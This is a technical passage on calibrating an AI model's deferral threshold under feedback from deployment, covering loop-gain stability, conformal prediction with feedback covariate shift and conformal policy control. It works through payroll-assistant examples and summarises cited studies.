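A randomized trial provides both a and b. In the payroll trial, a is 6 points when λ = 7 is the scoring threshold, and b is 1.7 points on questions gathered at λ = 7, so k is about 3.5. Measured at λ = 8, the other end of the interval, a is 3.9 points and b is 3.8, so k is about 1. On either figure, the loop seems to run away. Once the operator tries λ = 8, the deployed loss is 7.2%, so recalibrating would raise λ to 9 or higher, and the process may continue until the assistant defers everything.

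The deployed risk changes by a − b per unit of λ, so k exceeds 1 exactly when more caution raises the deployed risk. If errors rise after the threshold becomes more cautious, and the operator has ruled out outside changes as the cause, the operator should stop automatic recalibration.

The quality of the confidence score also affects k. When b is measured per unit of answer rate, it is the error rate among borderline tasks, those that a slightly higher λ would turn into deferrals. A score that places more errors near the threshold makes b larger, which brings k closer to zero for the same response from users.

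### A loop that oscillates

Suppose an assistant receives easy tasks, which it answers wrongly 5% of the time, and hard tasks, which it answers wrongly 50% of the time. Its score doesn't differ systematically between the two kinds, so at any threshold it answers the same share, u, of each. Users send it harder work when they see it answer more, and the hard share of incoming tasks is 0.889u³. This share is 11% when the assistant answers 50% of tasks and 65% when it answers 90%.

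The operator wants wrong answers on at most 5% of incoming tasks. Each month, using a sample large enough to ignore sampling error, the operator finds the answer rate u′ that would have met this target on last month's tasks:

u′ × (0.05 + 0.45 × 0.889u³) = 0.05,

which simplifies to

u′ = 1/(1 + 8u³).

Starting from an answer rate of 0.357, monthly recalibration gives:

| Month | Answer rate | Hard share of tasks | Deployed error |
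|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 4% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.733 | 35% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.899 | 65% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.975 | 82% | 41.1% |

In month 0 the error is below target, so the operator lowers the threshold to answer more. Many more hard tasks then arrive, and the error rises to three times the target. The operator cuts the answer rate to 0.241, the hard tasks disappear, and the data now seem to justify answering almost everything. The answer rate approaches a cycle between about 0.988 and 0.115, with deployed errors of about 43% and 0.6% respectively. If the number of tasks is the same every month, the average error is nearly 22%.

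Each of these recalibrations passes its own check, because the new threshold has a carried-over risk of exactly 5% on last month's tasks. An auditor who reviews only the calibration reports would find nothing wrong, so the audit should also compare each month's deployed error with the error the calibration predicted.

This loop has a fixed point at u = 0.5, where the deployed error is exactly 5%, but recalibration leads away from it because the loop gain there is −1.5. This is because each unit of answer rate alters the loss by 0.15 through the change in inputs, but by only 0.10 through the operator's control. Even a start at u = 0.49 ends in the same cycle.

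### Moving only part of the way

The operator can damp the oscillation by moving only a fraction g of the way from the current setting to the recalibrated one:

new u = (1 − g)u + g/(1 + 8u³).

Near a stable point, each round multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − g(1 − k). The loop settles if this number is between −1 and 1, which requires k to be below 1 and g to be below 2/(1 − k). In the example, k = −1.5, so the loop settles for any g below 0.8. With g = 0.5, it goes from 0.357 to 0.545, 0.490, 0.502 and then 0.499. At this g, the example settles from every starting point, because each round at least halves the distance to 0.5.

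Setting g to 1/(1 − k), which is 0.4 here, removes almost all of a small deviation in one round. The trial gives only an estimate of k, so an operator should calculate g from the most negative plausible value. If k could be as low as −3, g has to stay below 0.5.

Partial steps make the loop settle but do not keep every month within the target. In the first month after the change, the deployed error is 6.3%. An operator who can't accept a month over the target has to add a margin for the shift each step causes.

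Calibrating on data from several months has a similar damping effect. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) extended repeated risk minimization to use data sets from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They proved that this method converges to a stable point for a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than ordinary retraining can be guaranteed to. It also converged faster on several benchmarks.

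The gain in speed depends on how the operator weights the old data. If the operator in the example pools equal numbers of cases from the last two months, the loop settles, but the answer rate still reaches 0.70 after ten rounds. Half steps bring the loop within 0.001 of the stable point after four rounds. In general, if a loop starts near its stable point, pooling m months in equal parts makes it settle when k is between −m and 1.

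### A loop that slides

Users can also respond in the opposite direction. Suppose that deferrals drive away people with easy tasks, so the hard share is 0.2(1 − u). An assistant that answers everything then receives no hard tasks, and one that answers half receives 10%. With the same error rates and target, recalibration gives

u′ = 1/(1 + 1.8(1 − u)).

Starting from 0.95, the answer rate falls every month, to 0.917, 0.871, 0.811, 0.746 and then 0.687, and after ten months it is 0.565. It approaches a stable point at 0.556, where the loop gain is also 0.556. Each cut looks justified because the latest tasks really are harder than those before them.

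Answering everything, u = 1, is also a fixed point. Its deployed error is exactly 5% too, so it meets the target while serving nearly twice as many tasks. But its loop gain is 1.8, so any disturbance that lowers the answer rate starts the slide. The deployed error is only 5.2% at an answer rate of 0.95, and it never exceeds 5.5% on the way down. An operator who recalibrates to correct that 0.2-point excess ends up lowering the answer rate by almost 40 points.

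Half steps slow the slide but don't stop it. At u = 1 they reduce the multiplier from 1.8 to 1.4, still above 1, and the answer rate reaches 0.68 after ten months instead of five. No positive g stops the slide, because 1 − g(1 − k) exceeds 1 whenever k does. The operator has to change something other than the step size. For example, they could restore a high answer rate and wait to see whether the easy tasks return, or find a score that separates hard tasks from easy ones.

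The slide also depends on how readily users leave. If the hard share is c(1 − u), where a larger c means users leave more readily, the loop gain at u = 1 is 9c. With c = 0.1 the gain is 0.9, and the assistant returns to answering everything after a small disturbance. Above c = 1/9, or about 0.111, the gain exceeds 1 and the assistant slides to an answer rate of 1/(9c), which is 0.22 when c = 0.5.

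### Iterative conformal prediction for interacting agents

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated a loop of this kind with vehicles whose paths cross. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go and plans a route around them. A vehicle that uses conformal prediction also keeps a safety margin q, chosen so that the others' true positions stay within q of their predicted positions at a target rate. A wider margin, like a higher λ, means more caution. The other vehicles react to this vehicle, so changing q changes the paths and therefore the prediction errors that q has to cover.

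The method collects paths at the current margin, recalibrates, moves the margin a fraction of the way to the new value, and repeats. In the main experiments the fraction was 0.8 or 0.9, nearly a full step. Binny and Dixit prove that full recalibration converges if the product of two constants is below 1. One constant limits how far the distribution of paths moves when the margin changes by 1, and the other limits how far the calibrated margin moves when the distribution changes by 1. Their product bounds the size of the loop gain.

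The paper argues that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this bound can fail when few cases lie near the cutoff. Suppose 85% of prediction errors are 0 and 15% are 1, and the margin has to cover 85% of them. If 1% of all the errors then change from 0 to 1, the distribution moves by only 0.01, yet the margin jumps from 0 to 1. The first constant is finite if the planner's route varies smoothly with the margin, but vehicles that must choose which side to pass on might well switch abruptly.

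In the two-vehicle experiments, one vehicle used the margin, with a target miss rate of 15%. A miss means the other vehicle's true position fell outside the margin. Both methods used 1,000 calibration runs, one-off calibration all at once and the iterative method over four rounds. On 200 test runs, 96.5% succeeded with the iterative method and 90.5% with one-off calibration, where success means reaching the goal in time without a collision. One-off calibration was too cautious, with a miss rate of only 0.3% and some runs ending in deadlock.

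The four rounds show a damped oscillation. The miss rate was 0.2% after the first round, 16.6% after the second, and then 12.3% and 12.4%. The second round overshot toward boldness, with collisions in 6.5% of runs, and the margins then moved closer to a steady value. A loop gain between −1 and 0 would produce this pattern, although sampling noise may account for some of the movement.

With three vehicles, all using margins, and a 10% target, one-off calibration missed in 40.4% of predictions and the iterative method in 11.0%. However, the iterative method succeeded in only 87.5% of runs, compared with 88.5% for one-off calibration. A version that also retrained the predictor in each round missed in 7.1% of predictions and succeeded in 97.0% of runs.

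However, the three-vehicle loop met the stopping rule after about four rounds without having settled. When Binny and Dixit continued, the margins began to move again and drifted further apart. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. The oscillation was stronger when each step was closer to a full one, as expected from the condition on g. They also found that the second round gave the best balance of collisions, success and misses.

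One small change in the threshold therefore doesn't prove that a loop has settled. Partial steps make it easier to mistake a small change for settling, because with g = 0.2 the threshold moves only a fifth of the way to its recalibrated value. The operator should check the full gap between the deployed and recalibrated thresholds, and keep checking it for several rounds after it first becomes small.

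### Delayed responses

The examples above assume that users adjust fully within a month. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) instead let the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the deployed model. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for repeated retraining, and a lazier variant of it, to converge to an equilibrium, and show that this equilibrium is close to an optimal classifier.

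Gradual adjustment can steady a loop that would otherwise oscillate. In the oscillating example, suppose users close a fraction of the gap to their new habits each month, and the operator recalibrates in full on the newest tasks. Near the stable point, this has the same effect as a partial step of that size, so the loop settles if the fraction is below 0.8. At the pace assumed for the payroll trial, users close 59% of the gap in four weeks and 93% in twelve, so the loop would settle with monthly recalibration but oscillate with recalibration every twelve weeks. Waiting longer lets the operator measure each threshold's effect more accurately, but it also lets users' full response build up between recalibrations.

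Brown and colleagues also study groups that adapt at different speeds. If half the users in the example adjust within the month and the other half close only 20% of the gap each month, full recalibration still settles, but the deviation shrinks by only about a sixth each round.

Delay on the operator's side makes oscillation harder to control. Labels take time to collect, so the operator may be calibrating on tasks from the month before last. In the example, one extra month of delay lowers the largest step at which recalibration settles from 0.8 to 0.67. Two extra months lower it to 0.53, so half steps would only just settle.

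Brown and colleagues model the influence of past deployments as fading at a constant rate. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove this restriction and let the data depend in any way on the entire history of deployed models. This matters for abstention because users who lost trust during one bad month may not return when the old threshold is restored.

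### Several systems that recalibrate at once

If two assistants receive tasks from the same users, each one's threshold changes the other's inputs. Suppose a unit change in either assistant's deployed setting moves both assistants' recalibrated settings by −0.75. An operator who tests one assistant while the other stays fixed measures a loop gain of −0.75 and expects it to settle. But when both recalibrate together, the effects add to a combined gain of −1.5 and the assistants oscillate. With ten such assistants the combined gain is −7.5, and to settle, each would have to move less than 24% of the way toward its recalibrated setting in every round.

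*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that repeated updates can produce behavior more erratic than a cycle. In the paper's setting, several learners predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do when their own trades move the price they are forecasting. Each learner's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and more influential learners push harder. The learners improve their models in small steps, whose size depends on a learning rate. If the learning rates are small enough, the system converges to a stable point, which in this setting is also optimal.

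For any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence can make the system chaotic. Paths from two different starting points then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again, so a tiny error in measuring the current state ruins any long-range forecast. Adding learners raises the total influence and can produce chaos however small the learning rates are. A single learner with enough influence can also cause it. Chaos also appeared in simulations where the learners had only noisy estimates of their errors.

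Chaos requires a more complicated response than the one in the oscillating example, where a higher deployed answer rate always leads to a lower recalibrated one. If the operator recalibrates in full, the answer rate in that example can only settle or approach an alternation between two values.

### Drift that is partly external

Some users don't respond to the threshold, and their tasks dilute the feedback. Lee and Zrnic prove that, in their mixture model, an external share w lowers the theorem's ratio from εβ/γ to (1 − w)εβ/γ. Suppose half of the tasks in the oscillating example come from a steady source in which 11% are hard. The stable point stays at u = 0.5, but the loop gain halves to −0.75, so full recalibration settles, as it would with any external share above one third.

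If the external part drifts, the stable point moves with it, and recalibration has to follow. Lee and Zrnic measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with using each round's stable model. When the ratio is below 1, the regret is at most a constant times the sum of the starting distance and the total distance the stable point travels. The distance it travels depends on how fast the external data change, how large their share is, and how much that share varies.

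Their simulation shows both effects. It used credit data on 30,000 people, some of whose features could change in response to the deployed model, and mixed in an external group that did not respond to the model. A larger external share led to more regret when that group's average features jumped at random in each round, and to less regret when they stayed fixed.

Partial steps also make the deployed answer rate lag further behind a drifting stable rate. If the stable rate moves by a small amount d each month, the lag settles at d/(g(1 − k)). With k = −0.75, the lag is 0.57d for full steps and 1.14d for half steps. With k = 0.9, it is 10d even for full steps, so a loop that would settle in a steady environment can stay far from its target in a changing one.

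Sampling noise can hide all of these patterns. Near the stable point of the oscillating example, 199 calibration cases give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points in the loss, which causes a standard error of about 0.15 in the recalibrated answer rate. An operator would see large monthly swings even if users did not respond at all. Half steps reduce the resulting variation in the deployed rate to about 0.08, and also using 2,000 cases would reduce it to about 0.025.

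An operator with a long record can plot each recalibrated setting against the setting in force when the data arrived, and estimate the loop gain from the slope. But external drift biases this estimate. If hard tasks become steadily more common for outside reasons, both the deployed and the recalibrated answer rates fall over time, and the slope is positive even when the true gain is zero. A randomized trial avoids this bias.

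## Reweighting old calibration data when the system knows how its behaviour changed

Recalibrating after each change requires a fresh batch of labelled cases. An operator who knows how the mix of cases will change can sometimes reuse the old batch by giving more weight to the kinds of case that will become more common. Several such methods have guarantees, but these hold only if the weights are right.

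### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the basic method, weighted conformal prediction, to restore the coverage their prediction intervals had lost in the aerofoil experiment. Each calibration case gets a likelihood ratio r(x), the probability of input x in the new data divided by its probability in the old data.

Suppose the payroll assistant also estimates the tax due on a bonus and gives a range around each estimate. The operator wants the range to contain the true amount 60% of the time, and has five calibration cases, four routine and one cross-border. Routine cases are about to fall from 80% to 40% of the total, a ratio of 0.5. Cross-border cases are about to rise from 20% to 60%, a ratio of 3. Each case's score is the size of the assistant's error.

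| Case | Error | Ratio | Unweighted | Weight if the new case is routine | Weight if the new case is cross-border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $10 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| Routine | $20 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| Routine | $30 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| Routine | $50 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| Cross-border | $90 | 3 | 16.7% | 54.5% | 37.5% |
| New case | unknown | 0.5 or 3 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 37.5% |

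Each case's weight is its ratio divided by the sum of all six ratios, including the new case's. Nobody knows the new case's error yet, so the method treats it as infinite.

To find the range, the operator adds up the weights, starting with the smallest error, until they reach 60%. Without weighting, this happens at the fourth error, and the range is the estimate plus or minus $50. With weighting, the four routine errors add up to only 36% for a routine case and 25% for a cross-border one, so the range widens to plus or minus $90. At a 70% target, $90 would still be enough for a routine case. For a cross-border case, the five calibration weights add up to only 62.5%, so the range becomes infinite, because a single cross-border example is too little evidence for a 70% claim about such cases.

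To derive the weights, suppose somebody shuffles the six cases and hides which one is new. If p is the old input distribution and q the new one, the probability of the arrangement in which case i is new is proportional to q(xᵢ) times the product of p over the other five inputs. This equals r(xᵢ) times the product of p over all six. That product is the same whichever case is new, so case i is the new one with probability proportional to r(xᵢ). The distribution of correct answers given inputs also cancels, but only if it is the same in the old and new data.

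The same weights work for an abstention threshold. The operator takes the smallest λ for which

(sum of ratios of the errors at λ + r_new) / (sum of all ratios + r_new) ≤ α,

where r_new is the new case's ratio. A larger r_new raises the left side, so using the largest possible ratio gives one threshold that is cautious enough for every case.

The 199 payroll cases from the first section include 179 routine and 20 cross-border questions. At λ = 7 the assistant gets 5 routine and 4 cross-border questions wrong. If an office abroad raises the cross-border share from 10% to 30%, the ratios are 0.78 for routine questions and 3 for cross-border ones. The left side rises from 5% to (5 × 0.78 + 4 × 3 + 3)/202.2, or about 9.3%, so λ = 7 no longer passes. If the 6 errors at λ = 8 are split evenly between the two kinds, the left side is about 7% and that setting fails too.

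In the aerofoil experiment, weighting with the exact ratios raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, against a target of 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires new inputs but not their labels. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to its likelihood ratio. With the estimated ratios, average coverage was 91.0% for both logistic regression and random forests. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite ratio, so they limited the probability to between 0.01 and 0.99. Estimating ratios would be much harder for the text of employees' questions than for aerofoil inputs, which are five numbers each.

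Unequal weights also make the data less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σr)²/Σr², which gives about 138 for the 199 payroll cases. In the aerofoil experiment, coverage varied more between random splits with weighting than without it, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

### When the new distribution depends on the calibration data

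A shift caused by the threshold depends on the calibration data, unlike the shift in the example of the office abroad, so the shuffling argument needs a correction. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift and gave the first conformal method for it. They assume that the past cases are independent draws from one distribution.

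If case i had been the new one, the calibration set would have contained the actual new case instead of case i. The operator might then have chosen a different threshold, which would have changed the inputs the system received. The ratio for case i must therefore use the input distribution that this alternative calibration set would have produced.

In the payroll example, the rule chose λ = 7 because exactly 9 of the 199 cases were errors, the most it allows. Suppose that λ = 7 keeps the old mix of 10% cross-border questions and λ = 8 raises the cross-border share to 40%. Suppose also that the new case is one the assistant gets wrong at λ = 7, so the 200 cases contain 10 errors:

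- If one of the 10 errors was the new case, the other 199 contained 9 errors and the operator chose λ = 7. The mix did not change, so each of these cases has a ratio of 1, for a total of 10.
- If one of the 190 other cases was new, the remaining 199 contained 10 errors and the operator chose λ = 8. The 174 routine cases then have a ratio of 0.67 and the 16 cross-border cases a ratio of 4, for a total of 180.

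The chance that the new case is an error is 10/190, or 5.3%. Treating λ = 7 as fixed would give 10/200, exactly the 5% tolerance. The difference is small here, but it breaks the guarantee. To calculate the 5.3% figure, the operator also had to know the mix at λ = 8, a threshold that the actual data did not select.

Splitting the data avoids this correction. If the operator chooses the threshold on one half of the cases and evaluates it on the other, the second half had no influence on the new distribution, so ordinary weights are valid. Each stage then uses only half the data.

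#### The protein-design experiments

Fannjiang and colleagues had in mind engineers who train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose better ones. The engineers choose the procedure that generates the proposals, so they can often calculate the new input distribution exactly.

The first experiment used brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, the researchers trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 sequences and drew one new sequence, favoring those with high predicted brightness. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. When training data were scarce and the preference for bright sequences was strong, many intervals still spanned the whole range of brightness in the data.

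The researchers also tried ordinary weights, which ignore the feedback and often gave wider, more cautious intervals than the corrected method. The two methods agreed more closely with more training data or a weaker preference, because a single case then had less influence on the proposals. But ignoring the feedback understated the risk in the payroll calculation above, so an operator can't count on the error being cautious.

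A second experiment, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, had over 8.5 million labelled sequences, enough to split the data. Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting. At the strongest preference for high predicted performance, more than 17% of the proposed sequences got an infinite interval. A system that can defer would treat an infinite interval as a reason to defer.

### Many rounds of feedback

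An operator who recalibrates monthly creates a longer chain, in which each month's inputs depend on all earlier data. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the shuffling argument to this case, which they call multistep feedback covariate shift. Given a set of cases in unknown order, the probability that case i came last is

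(sum of f over all orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the joint probability density of the cases in a given order. Using these probabilities as weights guarantees coverage for any f that has a density, which explains the paper's title.

But the operator generally doesn't know f, and the number of orderings grows factorially, with more than 2 × 10¹⁸ for twenty cases. If the relation between input and correct answer stays fixed, the part of f that describes it cancels. The remaining part is the probability of each input given the data before it, and a system that selects its own inputs has access to these probabilities. If the first n cases are independent draws and the model ignores the order of its past data, the amount of computation after t rounds grows like (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). With 199 initial cases and ten rounds, this product is still about 10²³.

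The paper therefore approximates the weights by keeping only the factors from the last d rounds. With d = 2, the figure in this example falls to 208 × 209 = 43,472. The theorem covers only exact weights, so the support for the approximation comes from experiments.

Prinster and colleagues returned to the fluorescent proteins, now adding each measured proposal to the data before making the next. With a linear model, they started from 32 sequences, ran five rounds of design, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. The version with d = 2 kept coverage above the target throughout, while coverage under the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it in rounds two to four. They also ran ten rounds with a neural network, using 500 seeds. The versions with d = 3 and d = 4 both maintained the target coverage, and the one-step method did not. A depth of 4 was hardly better than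 3. Both kinds of weighting occasionally gave infinite intervals.

The longest test used active learning, in which a model repeatedly requests a label for an input it is uncertain about. Over 70 rounds and 350 seeds, the version with d = 3 maintained the target coverage on every data set. Unweighted conformal prediction, one-step weighting, and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its level after each observed error, all lost coverage. The comparison favors the weighted method in one respect, because it was given the exact probabilities behind every request.

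Intervals become infinite when the system moves far from its calibration data. The researchers found that limiting how strongly the system could favor particular inputs kept the intervals finite without losing coverage. An operator can therefore restrict a change in behavior as well as measure the uncertainty it causes.

### Choosing a policy with the data that certify it

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as answering or deferring when a question has a certain score. The methods above can certify a policy that is already fixed. Their guarantees do not hold if the operator uses the same calibration data to choose among several policies, because the choice favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

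A policy with a true risk of 8% will make 9 or fewer errors on 199 cases, and so pass a 5% test, about 4% of the time. If the operator tests 20 of these policies and their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. Testing the policies on the same cases makes their estimates correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the bias.

Conformal risk control avoids this problem only if making the system more cautious never increases the loss. That is no longer guaranteed when the abstention threshold also affects which inputs the system receives.

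### Conformal policy control

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues build the choice of policy into the calibration. Their method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose risk the operator already knows to be within the tolerance, and an optimized policy π₁ that performs better but may be unsafe. It then limits how much more likely than the safe policy the new one can make any action:

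new probability of action a in situation x ∝ min(π₁(a | x), C × π₀(a | x)).

C is the cap on the likelihood ratio. A very small cap reproduces the safe policy after rescaling, and a very large one reproduces the optimized policy.

Suppose that on borderline payroll questions the safe policy answers 20% of the time and the optimized policy 80%. The operator has 199 borderline questions that the safe policy handled. The safe policy deferred 159 and answered 40, 3 of them wrongly.

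| Cap C | Chance of answering | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 4.95% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 7.9% |

At C = 1, both actions have a capped value of 0.2, so the new policy answers half the time. Each answered case gets a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each deferred case gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The three wrong answers contribute 7.5. The method adds 2.5 for the next case, treating it as a wrong answer with the largest possible ratio, which brings the sum to 10. Dividing 10 by the total of 201.9 gives 4.95%.

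With a 5% tolerance, the operator chooses C = 1. The search has to start at the smallest cap and stop before the first failure. The method does not accept a higher cap that passes after a lower one has failed, because the pass may be a lucky estimate, which would make the selection unreliable.

#### Rejection sampling

Rescaling requires adding up the capped probabilities of all possible actions, which is simple with two actions but infeasible for a language model that can produce an enormous number of different replies. Rejection sampling avoids this sum. The system draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, C × π₀/π₁), and draws again after each rejection.

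At C = 1, it accepts a proposed answer with probability 0.2/0.8 = 25% and always accepts a deferral. From 100 proposals, it accepts on average 20 answers and 20 deferrals, which matches the 50% in the table. Each decision takes 2.5 draws on average. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy means fewer proposals are rejected. Neither policy needs retraining, so the operator can change the tolerance and recalibrate only the cap.

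#### The guarantee

For a loss between 0 and 1 and a tolerance α below one half, the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. At a 5% tolerance, an ε of 1% raises the bound from 5% to 5.95%.

This extra term may be large if errors are rare. In the table, a fourth wrong answer would raise the estimate at C = 1 to 6.2% and cut the chosen cap to 0.5. Before relying on the 5%, an operator should therefore check how much the cap moves when a single case changes.

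The theorem also assumes exact weights, but in practice the method treats all past data as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample. Prinster and colleagues don't prove how much these approximations affect the bound.

#### The three experiments

The first experiment tested a related method for losses that depend directly on a threshold but can rise or fall as the threshold becomes more cautious. The method chooses the least cautious threshold that passes with all more cautious thresholds also passing. The task was to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions while controlling the share of false claims among those kept. Ordinary conformal risk control can't target such a share, as the first section explained. Averaged over 25 random splits, the new method kept the false share at or below every target level,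 and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Its theorem requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim is removed, so the support for this use is mostly empirical. Conformal policy control needs smoothness only in the policy, which the cap ensures.

The second experiment applied the cap to active learning on three data sets, covering robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The researchers marked some inputs as forbidden and allowed the system to select them up to 20% of the time. The method kept the selection of forbidden inputs at that level while prediction error fell. On some data sets, the final error was lower than without the cap.

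In the third, a small language model proposed changes to artificial sequences designed to imitate problems in molecular engineering. Each sequence had 32 positions with 32 possible symbols, and many combinations were infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. The cap kept that share near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60% sometimes gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted. Such tolerances make sense when a violation wastes one test, but we can infer little from this result about a payroll assistant with a limit of 5%.

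### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Conformal policy control limits the average loss over many possible calibration sets. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that the policy chosen in a given round exceeds the tolerance with probability at most δ.

The method first replaces the earlier approximations to the permutation weights. It builds a table with a row for each round and a column for each case, where each entry is the probability that the policy in that round would have taken the action in that case. It rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, a procedure called Sinkhorn's algorithm, and uses the last row as the weights. These weights take all rounds into account instead of only the last d. In a test on breast-cancer data, they led to lower risk than the d-round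 approximation, but the gap narrowed as d increased.

The method then adds a safety margin to account for choosing among candidate policies. For each candidate, it multiplies every case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution and sums the results. It records the largest total across candidates and repeats the whole process many times. The margin is the value that these largest totals exceed a fraction δ of the time. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is within the tolerance. If none passes, the system uses the safe policy. Because the margin allows for the worst underestimate among all candidates, the operator can pick any candidate that passes.

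This guarantee is asymptotic. It bounds the failure probability by δ only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so it gives an operator with 199 cases no formal assurance. It also requires a fixed, finite list of candidates, a positive probability for every action, and situations drawn independently from one distribution.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- In breast-cancer diagnosis, the system had to keep its rate of missed cancers below 4%. It started with 50 cases and added 20 per round.
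- In stock selection, it had to choose the worst investment no more than 10% of the time.
- On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions for language models, it could refuse to answer and had to keep errors among its answers below 10%.

The experiments used 500 runs of each of the first two tasks and 200 calibration histories for the third. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest risk on all three tasks, and it met its high-probability target in practice.

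The SafetyBench task is the closest of these to an abstention threshold, but it contained no feedback. The researchers fixed the sequence of models in advance to make the policy change more sharply, and the questions did not depend on earlier refusals. The results show that the method can control refusals as a model changes, but it has not been tested when refusals change what people ask.

### Applying these methods to deferral

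Reweighting is most promising when the system changes its own later situations without any reaction from users. In the 20-step example from the second section, an operator could use the old runs to predict how cutting the deferral rate from 10% to 2% would affect errors at the last step. A run that reaches the last step without help is 0.98²⁰/0.9²⁰ = 5.5 times as likely under the new rate, and the remaining runs together are 0.38 times as likely. With these weights, the old runs give the correct error rate of 10.3%, up from 2.7%. Only about 24 of 199 old runs would reach the last step without help, so the effective sample size is about 52. The prediction also assumes that the environment responds to each action as it did before.

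#### Users' choices are outside the system's control

When users respond to the threshold, the likelihood ratio of a case has two factors:

r(x, a) = [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] × [π_new(a | x)/π_old(a | x)].

The system knows the second factor, which describes its own actions. The first factor describes which questions users send, and both conformal policy control and the method of Guo and colleagues assume it is 1.

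If it isn't 1, reweighting by actions alone estimates the carried-over risk instead of the deployed risk. In the payroll example, the operator would expect a loss of 3.3% at λ = 8 even with correct weights for the assistant's actions, but the actual loss is 7.2%.

A randomized trial can supply the missing factor. If groups at λ = 8 send 40% cross-border questions and groups at λ = 7 send 10%, the ratios are 0.67 for routine questions and 4 for cross-border ones. Weighting the loss at λ = 8 on the old questions by these ratios gives 0.9 × 0.67 × 2% + 0.1 × 4 × 15% = 7.2%. The operator needs only the categories of the new questions, not their correct answers, so the trial requires far less labelling. It gives no information about λ = 9, which would need its own trial group.

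Errors in the estimated ratios weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) predicts outcomes under one policy from data gathered under another, and proves that coverage can fall short of its target by up to half the average absolute error in the ratios. If the cross-border share was estimated at 30% from the trial when it was really 40%, this shortfall could reach 10 percentage points, reducing a 90% guarantee to 80%. The error in the payroll estimate would be smaller, with a predicted loss of 5.9% instead of 7.2%. But errors of a percentage point or more matter to an operator with a 5% tolerance.

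#### A fixed threshold leaves some actions untried

Every reweighting method requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. A hard abstention threshold violates this requirement. If the payroll assistant never answers questions that score 6, π₀ is zero for answering them, and so is C × π₀ for any finite cap C, so conformal policy control would never allow the assistant to start answering them.

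Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one, which ensures that the optimized policy can do whatever the safe policy does. The abstention problem requires the reverse, so the safe policy has to answer some of the borderline questions. An assistant that defers every question is therefore useless as a reference policy, even though it has zero loss.

Old data also helps little if the safe policy rarely answered. Suppose the safe policy answers 1% of borderline questions and the optimized policy answers 80%. Each answered case has a ratio of 80. Among 199 cases, about 2 would be answers, and the effective sample size would be about 3. The next case's weight would be about 29%, so no estimate could meet a 5% tolerance at the full optimized policy. The operator would have to raise the answering rate gradually and collect new cases as it rises.

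One-step tasks have an easier solution. If the operator checks the drafts for the deferred questions, they can score each case at any threshold without dividing by π₀. This doesn't work for tasks with several steps, because checking an unused action at step 3 doesn't reveal what situation the agent would have faced at step 4.

#### The correct answer may change

The weights are also wrong if the relation between input and outcome changes, which can happen when the logs are incomplete. Taufiq and colleagues show that a change of policy changes this relation if the analysis leaves out the action. An employee with a tax question may get a wrong answer 10% of the time when the assistant replies and 1% when the payroll team does. As the assistant replies more often, the same question leads to more wrong answers. Recording which of them replied solves this, provided that nothing unrecorded affects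 both who replies and the outcome. If payroll staff take over questions that look tricky and the logs don't record why, the assistant's recorded success rate will be higher than it would be if the assistant answered every question.

Users can also change the relation, for instance by rewording questions until the assistant's drafts agree. Reweighting such a question doesn't correct its outcome. If error rates in a trial differ on the same kind of question at a common scoring threshold, the operator can look for a finer division of the questions that explains the gap. If no division explains it, the old labels no longer describe the new questions, and the operator has to collect new labels at the new threshold.

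## Relaxing a threshold in steps with a margin for the shift each step causes

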